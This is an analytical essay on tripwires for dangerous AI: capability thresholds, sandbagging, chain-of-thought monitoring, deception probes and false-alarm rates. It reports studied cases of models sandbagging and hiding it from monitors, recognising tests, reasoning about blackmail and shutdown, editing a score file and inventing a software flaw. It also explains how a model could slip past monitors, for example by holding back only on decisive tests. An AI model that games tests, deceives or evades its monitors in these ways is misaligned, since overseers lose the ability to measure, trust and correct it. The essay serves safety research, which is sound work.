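OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of ability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have suitable security while developing such a model and adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model poses a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

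At the Critical level, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would be good enough. This is the framework's closest equivalent to Bostrom's ability tripwire, but the halt is meant to be temporary, and OpenAI writes the standard that ends it. The company may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI admits the change, stays more protective than the competitor, and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully increase.

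The decision takes several steps. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that indicate a model may have reached a level. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them, recommend safeguards, or ask outside experts to investigate further. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. These steps make sense if the tests are unreliable, but each one adds to *R*.

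On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI tightened the isolation of test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

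OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, 25 days later. In expert-led assessments, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation before acting, those 25 days would have counted as response time, and a quarterly trip level of 59% would have had to fall to about 52%. OpenAI was right to act on "cannot rule out", which makes uncertainty a reason to trip the wire.

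Even so, OpenAI seems to have had no safety margin at the Critical level. It says the difference between the two announcements was the amount of evidence, so Astra had probably already reached the dangerous level when the tests first raised the alarm. The High level had provided an earlier warning. In February, OpenAI first released a model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it kept strengthening its cyber safeguards over the following months.

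When Astra reached Critical, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards instead of shutting the model down, and concluded that they reduced the risk enough for release. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead of such monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers. The automatic stops apply to individual tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a flagged task stops if it comes through the programming interface, while users of ChatGPT or Codex may get a chance to review the action.

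Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the company's two best-known thresholds, which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 abilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 abilities could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

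Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards already used for the Fable models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), biologists can apply for verification if the safeguards obstruct their work. Anthropic passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

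Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can access Mythos directly. A company can also restrict a model when no threshold requires it. According to *Section 1* of third-party notes on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic limited access because of the model's hacking abilities, not because Anthropic's own policy required it.

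Deciding whether a model reaches the CB-2 threshold has become harder. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, its system card, reposted as *Claude Fable 5*, called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold, even though it believed the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

The threshold had also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, compares two versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules for handling dangerous abilities. The older wording covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer wording requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and ConductAtlas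 has only medium confidence in its reading. But a model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them, so whatever Anthropic intended, the new threshold looks harder to meet. If the threshold rises as models approach it, a safety margin below it is of little use.

Some thresholds concern how much AI speeds up AI development. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement applies if AI lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and sustain that pace for several months. At that pace, OpenAI could develop three new generations during three months of confirmation. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. Anthropic similarly looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute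 to AI, and did not find one with Opus 5.5. Waiting to confirm that a speedup is sustained avoids false alarms, but it also lets AI capabilities advance further before the threshold is met.

### When a model scores below its real ability

The formula treats the test score as the system's true ability, but a model may do badly because the testers gave it poor tools, asked in the wrong way, or did not remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. Getting a model to show everything it can do is called elicitation. OpenAI tries to test versions that almost never refuse, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds. It still treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

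If a test draws out only a share *s* of the real ability, the developers must multiply the trip level by *s* as well. With quarterly tests, a four-month doubling time and an immediate response, a test that reveals 70% of the ability needs a trip level of about 41% instead of 59%. But nobody knows *s*. Testers can find out which of two methods draws out more ability, but a method nobody has thought of yet might draw out still more.

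Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) describes a test of whether Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions, a skill that the misaligned coding assistant in Kovařík and colleagues' model depends on. Anthropic concluded that it had elicited the ability too poorly to have much confidence in the result, and it had no substitute test. Mowshowitz would therefore assume that future models have the ability. This is the right default for an ability tripwire, because failing a poor test is little evidence that a model lacks the ability.

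A model might also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Claude 3.7 briefly planned to do this in its biology test. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as a research category and suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or working from a cautious upper estimate of what the model would score if it tried.

Lowering the trip level can compensate for poor elicitation, but it doesn't stop a model from deliberately staying below the level, wherever it is set. Keeping the level secret helps a little, because a model that doesn't know the level has to underperform by a wide margin to be safe, and a sudden loss of a skill such as programming is easy to notice. But the model may not need to know the level if it can imitate an older model that its makers considered harmless.

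To look for sandbagging in Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-ability tests, including some from partly trained versions. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic assumes a sandbagging model would probably mention its plan in its written reasoning at least once. That is reasonable for a model that holds back everywhere. But if a model held back in 5% of the tests and revealed this in its reasoning in 5% of those, the sample would contain only two or three such transcripts on average, and even a perfect grader would have about an 8% chance of finding none. A model that held back only on the handful of tests that decide a threshold would be much harder to catch. Mowshowitz expects the method to fail just when models become dangerous. He offers no evidence for the timing, but models that reason more carefully about their tests will presumably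 also be more careful about what they write down.

### Sudden jumps and saturated tests

Ability may not grow smoothly either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations of its safety argument, including that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might already be better at acting covertly than the company believes. The notes on Mythos Preview describe that model as a larger jump than most earlier releases. If a new model could be four times as able as the last one the developers tested, the trip level would have to be no more than 25% of the dangerous level, however little time passed between the two models.

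A trigger for fast improvement won't prevent this kind of overshoot, because developers see the jump only after it has happened. Testing during training is more useful, since it breaks one large step into several small ones. Anthropic's sample from Opus 4.6 shows that the company runs at least some of its dangerous-ability tests on unfinished models. Developers would still find out too late if an ability appeared abruptly between two of those tests, but they could keep the gaps between tests short in amount of training as well as in months.

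Tests can also become saturated, which means models score so close to full marks that the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. In December 2024, Karnofsky considered the easy tests of the time adequate because models still failed them, but warned that such tests would eventually provide neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger. Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

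METR has the same difficulty with long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In the earlier example, where 40-hour hacking tasks marked the dangerous level, developers who tested quarterly could set the trip level at almost 24 hours. They couldn't reliably determine with METR's current tasks whether a model had reached that level.

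The developers could still use the saturated test as a tripwire if they stopped every model that reached its 16-hour ceiling. That is 40% of the dangerous level, which at a four-month doubling time leaves just over five months for the next test and the response together. However, they may stop a model five months before it becomes dangerous, which is a long time in a competitive industry.

Companies have tended to rely on judgement instead. *Section 2* of the Mythos Preview notes says that Anthropic's policy moved in February 2026 from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall assessments of risk, and that the model saturated many of the concrete tests. In July, Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". The complaint is a little unfair, because experts can consider things that a score leaves out. But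 a tripwire is supposed to bind people before they have a finished model waiting for release, and an overall assessment made at the end doesn't do that.

The alternative is to build harder tests, which takes time and often people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision, points out that the decision depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test known to the reviewers dated from May 2026, three months before Mythos 5.1 came out. Human trials are probably better evidence than another automated test, but a company can't repeat them every few weeks, and the formula requires a lower trip level when the interval between tests is longer.

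Another reason OpenAI replaced ExploitBench was possible contamination. Astra might have seen the published flaws or their solutions during training, in which case a perfect score would partly reflect memory. OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Later models can train on discussions of those 20 flaws, so OpenAI will need another set.

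## Monitoring what happens inside the system

A content tripwire responds to what a monitor finds in a system's internal processing or written reasoning. It might therefore expose a model that holds back on purpose, which an ability test can't do because the model's score looks just like a weaker model's.

Bostrom's example of what to monitor was a change in how an AI represents its final values, and IEET's summary of the proposal describes the monitoring as continuous. Developers would have to find where the system stores its values, record them while the system is still acceptable, and distinguish harmful changes from the many that ordinary training makes. In a handwritten program, this might mean watching a single variable, but a language model's goals, if it has any, depend on billions of numbers that training adjusted together.

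Babcock and colleagues compared a semantic tripwire to an assert statement. A programmer who writes "assert balance ≥ 0" to halt the program if a balance becomes negative knows what "balance" stands for. A semantic tripwire would have to assert something like "no plan to deceive the developers", in a place the AI couldn't read.

Hiding the check from a language model has turned out to be easier than deciding what to check. The software that runs the model can copy its internal numbers to a separate program, which the model can't see unless someone gives it access to the files. Developers still have nothing as clear as "balance" to check, but they have two partial substitutes, the text in which a model reasons and detectors trained on its internal activity.

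### Reading the chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. This doesn't require anyone to understand the first model's internal numbers, and a person can check what the second model flagged.

The chain of thought is most useful when the model's actions are ambiguous. Deleting a company's files is incriminating by itself. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out that if a model does poor work on a safety research task, its actions may not reveal whether it lacked the ability or held back. The model's chain of thought might show which it was.

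OpenAI measures this usefulness, which it calls monitorability, by having one model do a task and another, the monitor, answer a question about what the first one did. For example, researchers might put a hint in a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the answer. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the actions.

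A model's written reasoning is reliable evidence mainly when the model can't do the task without it. On a long problem, the model uses its chain of thought as scratch paper. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems during a programming job, and chose problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A monitor that saw everything and was looking for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time.

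Models can solve easier problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI tested models that could not write any reasoning and estimated their time horizons on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. If the figure is roughly right, Astra can do some reasoning that would take a person half an hour and leave no trace of it in the text.

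A written explanation may also misstate the reasons for an answer. In one set of health questions, researchers intervened in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the intervention. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to present a workaround as normal reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but a monitor that relied on the text would be misled whether or not the misstatement was deliberate.

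Astra can also control how it writes its reasoning when asked. OpenAI gave models exam questions with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer, so the text did not show the computation that produced that answer.

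### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor would look for. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap between Astra and Sol largely closed in several tests but remained in two.

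OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave, in some tests with an instruction to hide it, and measured how often monitors noticed:

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Caught from reasoning alone | Caught by a monitor that also saw actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a honeypot, with no mention of monitoring | 100% | 100% |
| Do badly on a dangerous-knowledge exam and hide it | Under 11% | Close to 0% |
| Do badly on programming tasks and hide it | 0% | 2.1% |

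The monitor in the last column differs between rows. For the two sandbagging tests, it was the first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system, which wasn't looking specifically for sandbagging. Even so, the monitors' poorer results on those tests are a problem for ability tripwires. Developers most need monitors for sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong exam answer is harder to spot than an attack on a honeypot. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

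Sol was much easier to catch. On the same exam, the monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors, even when OpenAI had told Sol to hide them. In the honeypot test, Astra also became harder to catch when it learned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, although nobody had asked it to hide anything.

OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside text about something else. But the claim about restrictions depends on alignment tests that Astra may recognise as tests. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo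 therefore didn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence either way.

Nobody has established the cause of the decline. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, along with its ability to work without written reasoning. Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what it is doing, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward particular kinds of reasoning to any significant extent. If the main cause is that better models need less written reasoning, further progress will make the problem worse. Gizmodo noted that a 2025 paper co-authored by OpenAI researchers called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

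OpenAI promises not to accept further decline in monitorability beyond "a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that its models are aligned, but it gives no figure for that limit. With a figure and an automatic halt to training, the promise would be a tripwire on monitorability, which seems sensible to have before the next decline.

For now, OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra is closer to an alarm, because it pages people who can stop the work. A stricter system might stop a model whenever it was about to take a consequential action with little or no written reasoning. With Astra, this would interrupt a lot of harmless work. Outsiders would find such a system even harder to run, because they often receive only summaries of the reasoning. AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks.

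### How a probe works

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought. One candidate is a probe, which examines the numbers from which the model produces its text, rather than the text itself. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list, *x*, of perhaps several thousand of these numbers, called activations. A probe turns *x* into a score.

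A widely reused design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced it on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. Adapted to a tripwire, it works as follows:

1. Researchers present true statements to the model, with an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. They save the activations after layer 22 and label them accordingly.
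2. They fit a direction *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w*·*x* + *b* is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. The method, logistic regression, converts a score *z* into a probability of deception, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and chooses the *w* and *b* that best fit the labels. A penalty on large values in *w* makes the probe less likely to rely on quirks of the examples.
3. They run the probe on 1,000 ordinary responses and set a threshold that few of them exceed. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten of the 1,000 would score above it.
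4. When the model writes something new, the probe scores every token. If the average score is above the threshold, the system shuts the model down.

Suppose *x* had only two numbers, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. An activation of (0.2, 0.6) would score 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.7, and an activation of (0.9, 0.3) would score 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0. With a threshold of 0.8, only the second would trigger the tripwire.

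The calculation takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed *x*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that this makes probes attractive for monitoring misuse, since the alternative is to have another language model read the whole output. Earlier studies that the paper reviews found that probes often detect deceptive intent or high-stakes conversations sooner than classifiers that read text.

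### How well probes detect deception

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of AI agents at work. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. But when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying transcripts. When the threshold allowed 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

AUROC summarises performance across every threshold, including ones that would set off constant false alarms. A tripwire has to work at strict thresholds, where this probe missed more than four in five cases. How strict they must be depends largely on how rare real deception is. A broader detector that also looked for concealment and equivocation did worse than the falsification probe, catching 35.9% at the 2% setting.

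The experiment also recorded activations from a different model than the one that did the falsifying. The transcripts came from Google's Gemini, and the researchers replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe could therefore detect when GLM represented a transcript as dishonest, but it had no access to Gemini's own activations. This makes it more like a low-compute text monitor than a content tripwire in Bostrom's sense.

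A probe on the acting model's own activations may still learn the wrong thing. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on examples in a neutral style learned shortcuts that failed after trivial changes to the text. Adding just four other styles to the training data made the probes work on styles they hadn't seen. This is encouraging because it suggests the activations contain information about deception that is separable from style.

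In the same study, the probes detected whether the model had been instructed to deceive, regardless of whether the deception succeeded. This is partly an advantage for a tripwire, which should fire before a lie succeeds. However, the dangerous case is an AI that deceives its makers without being instructed to, and a probe that learned to recognise the instruction might miss that deception.

A probe might also respond to the topic of deception instead of an intent to deceive. In the two-number example, a model helping a novelist write about a swindler might have activations of (0.85, 0.25). Its score would be 0.95, so the tripwire would shut down an honest assistant. Developers can reduce this problem by including plenty of honest writing about lies among the honest examples and testing the probe on topics missing from the training data.

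*Telling FIBS* (2026) takes a similar approach, training probes on what it describes as the most diverse set of falsehoods so far. It then tests them on long transcripts of sabotage and on models that lie about a hidden goal. It cites evidence that a model may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. If so, no single *w* can detect them all, and developers will need several probes or a more complicated formula. It also mentions a study in which access to a model's internals did not help an AI agent audit the model for misalignment, so a signal may exist inside a model without being much use to an auditor.

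### Where the labels come from

All these probes depend on someone knowing which examples are deceptive. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses four of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets: one of role-play, two based on insider trading, and one in which models sandbag. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled each response honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. Removing them is reasonable for studying how probes generalise, but a tripwire would have to score them too, and they are probably the hardest to score.

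The deception in such datasets is staged. A model playing a crooked trader may activate the processes it uses for role-play, which might differ from those it would use to deceive its developers for its own ends. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* studies censored Chinese models as a more natural setting, though a model that withholds facts because its developers trained it to is still different from one that plots against them.

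Nobody has labelled examples from a superintelligence. Developers couldn't simply reuse the *w* from a weaker model, because the numbers in another model's activations generally mean different things. They could fit a new probe by asking the superintelligence to lie, but it might represent its real lies differently from the ones it tells on request. Collecting real lies would require another method of catching them. Labellers would also mark any lie that fooled them as honest, which would train the probe to let similar lies through.

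### Unspoken words in the model's activations

One way to avoid labelling deception is to translate activations into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) does this with the Jacobian lens, a technique that finds the words a model's activations dispose it to say, now or later, even if it never says them.

Suppose *h* is the activation at some layer *ℓ* and token *t*. A small change to *h* affects the final layer at that token and every later one. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes the effect of any such small change. The researchers average this matrix over tokens and 1,000 varied prompts:

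*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J*ℓ and apply the model's usual last step, which converts final-layer activations into a score for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring entries form a short list that a person can read. Averaging over many prompts filters out effects specific to one context and leaves the model's general readiness to mention a concept. Anthropic, where the researchers work, uses the name "J-space" for the set of activation patterns they found.

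In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that found out an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. These words appeared before the model had written anything, early enough for a tripwire to stop the model before it acted.

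Yet Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. A tripwire set to fire on "blackmail" would have stopped a model that noticed the opportunity and declined it. A person who reads those emails would probably think of blackmail too. The early signal gives developers time, but they can't always tell from it whether an AI intends to give in to a temptation or has only recognised it.

The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model represented the situation as artificial. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for such words from the model's activations, the share of runs in which its output stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This is stronger evidence than a probe usually provides, because removing the patterns changed what the model did, whereas a probe may detect information that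 the model stores but never uses.

Some of the other cases look more like intent. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values. In another case, the model failed to find a software flaw and decided to invent one. The lens showed "fake" as the model wrote the word "add", before its own text contained any sign of deception. But in a third case, the lens showed "hiding" before the model had anything to hide. The researchers attribute the word to a prompt that had described the model's tool calls as private, so the lens can still pick up a topic that could be mistaken for intent.

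The test closest to Bostrom's example used a model that colleagues had trained to exploit biases in its grading system and to conceal this aim. The lens showed "reward" or "bias" at the start of the model's responses, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" It showed neither word in a version without the hidden aim. Developers could run a fixed set of routine questions through each new version of a model and halt training if the lens showed suspicious words, much as the original Tripwire program compared files with their stored fingerprints.

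It is hard to tell which words are suspicious. Gurnee and colleagues knew the hidden aim in advance. Without that knowledge, ordinary words like "reward" and "bias" would attract little attention. The lens works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense even to the researchers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) mentions that Neel Nanda, who leads a team studying the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on another model, but he did not test the lens as a tripwire.

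The J-space also accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When Anthropic removed its contents, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing. As with written reasoning, a model needs the J-space for a complicated new plan, but perhaps not for something it has practised. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space.

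Current models seem to have limited control over the J-space, which makes it promising for monitoring. When researchers told a Claude model not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the concept still appeared in the J-space in nearly every trial. Models may gain more control over it, as they did over written reasoning between GPT-5.5 and Astra.

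## False alarms, misses and delay

The developers of any tripwire have to decide how much evidence is enough to stop the system. For a probe, they set a threshold on its score. The hit rate is the share of dangerous events that trip the wire, and dangerous events that don't trip it are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that trip it.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Suppose an AI carries out a million action sequences, of which 10 are dangerous, and a detector scores each one. The scores of the safe sequences form a bell curve, and those of the dangerous ones form another of the same width, further up the scale. The curves overlap a little, so no threshold separates them perfectly:

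| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms | Dangerous sequences caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 50,000 | 9.9 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 95% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 1,000 | 8.1 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 100 | 6.0 | 6% |
| 0.001% | 38% | 10 | 3.8 | 28% |

### Why most alarms are false

When unsafe sequences are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI processes a million sequences a day and 10 of them are unsafe. A detector with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch an average of 9.5 unsafe sequences a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If each alarm triggered an automatic shutdown, the AI would be stopped about every nine seconds, almost always because of a false alarm.

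Overlooking the rarity of the danger is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a similar case for computer break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Based on studies of power stations and paper mills, he thought most operators lose faith in a device well before false alarms become that common.

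The absence of an alarm is less informative than it looks. In the million-sequence example, only one unflagged sequence in about two million is dangerous, but a detector that never fired would also classify 99.999% of the sequences correctly, because so few are dangerous.

Benchmarks can hide the problem because they contain far more dangerous examples than real use does. If half the examples were dangerous, 99% of this detector's alarms would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that such scores reveal little about deployment, where the acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how many alarms people can review. Reviewing 10,000 alarms at five minutes each would take 833 hours. Some monitors can't achieve a low enough false-alarm rate at any threshold that still lets them fire. If a monitor grades sequences from 0 to 10 and gives 3% of the safe ones a 10,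 even a threshold of 10 gives a 3% false-alarm rate.

The right threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a needless shutdown does harm *F* and a miss does harm *M*, stopping the system is worthwhile when the probability that an alarm is real exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is 1,000 times *F*, that limit is about 0.1%, and alarms from the detector with the 1% false-alarm rate are slightly less likely than that to be real. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, recommend that regulators tolerate lower probabilities for more extreme outcomes. A catastrophe could easily do more than 1,000 times as much harm as a needless shutdown, which could justify stopping at every alarm. The AI would then stop every nine seconds and do no useful work, so developers who accept this reasoning should leave the AI switched off until they have a better detector.

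False alarms also accumulate when a detector checks the same task repeatedly. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent checks. Gao then tested monitors on an agent that had read malicious instructions planted in its data. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen beforehand to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0% on new data.

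Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and considers the test too small for firm conclusions. Gao also shows that developers need at least 59 independent safe cases before they can claim, with 95% confidence, that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

### Second checks and milder responses

One remedy is to have a second detector check whatever the first one flags. If the second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, the 10,000 false alarms would fall to about 100, and the pair would still catch nine of the ten dangerous sequences.

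In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about anything the first flags. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% in 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, which raised misses from 6.6% to 17% in a separate set of 52 real cases.

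With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. In the million-sequence example, the two-stage error rates would still produce about 4,000 false alarms for 8.3 real ones, far too many for automatic shutdown.

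Auto mode therefore responds to most alarms by blocking the action, telling Claude why, and letting it look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops Claude and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the process. If every alarm ended the session, a task with 500 checked actions would have about an 87% chance of ending needlessly, assuming the false alarms are independent.

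This leniency makes misses more likely. Suppose an agent keeps attempting something dangerous, and each attempt has a 17% chance of getting past the classifier. A tripwire that shut the agent down at the first block would miss it 17% of the time, while one that waited for three blocks in a row would miss it 43% of the time. The real figure for three blocks could be lower, because a classifier that blocks one attempt will probably block similar ones, or higher, because the agent learns from each block.

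Developers could reserve shutdown for signals that harmless systems almost never give. For at least half of the shutdowns in the example to be justified, the false-alarm rate could be no higher than about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, developers would need about 300,000 independent trials on harmless systems, with no false alarms, to establish a rate that low. Honeypots come closest to meeting this standard, since a harmless system has little reason to interact with one. But a harmless agent that searches every file in a folder might still open a fake password file. Honeypots would also miss any agent that recognised them.

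### Voting

Nuclear engineers reduce both false alarms and misses by using several sensors and acting only when a set number of them agree. A training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes two to four instruments for each protective function, electrically isolated and physically separated. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) analyses a Westinghouse design that measures pressure in part of the cooling system with four sensors and shuts the reactor down if any two read too high.

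Suppose four independent channels each have a 1% chance of a false trip and a 10% chance of missing a real danger. Their combined performance depends on how many must agree:

| Channels needed for a shutdown | False trips | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 3.9% | 0.01% |
| Two of four | 0.06% | 0.37% |
| Three of four | 0.0004% | 5.2% |
| Four of four | 0.000001% | 34% |

A one-of-four rule misses a danger only if all four channels miss it, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. A two-of-four rule also misses it if only one channel responds, which raises the probability to 0.1⁴ + 4 × 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.37%. A single channel misses 10% of dangers and also trips falsely more often than the two-of-four rule. In the million-sequence example, a three-of-four rule would produce about four false alarms and catch 9.5 of the 10 dangerous sequences on average, which would make automatic shutdown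 practical.

Reactor designers can't just choose the rule with the fewest misses, because needless shutdowns are also risky. The NRC once considered a proposal to change the testing and repair rules for Westinghouse trip systems. It expected the systems to be available slightly less often but to cause fewer needless shutdowns. This would raise the risk of a core melt after a failed shutdown and lower the risk of one after a needless shutdown. The operators of an AI that helps run a hospital would face a similar choice.

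### When the channels fail together

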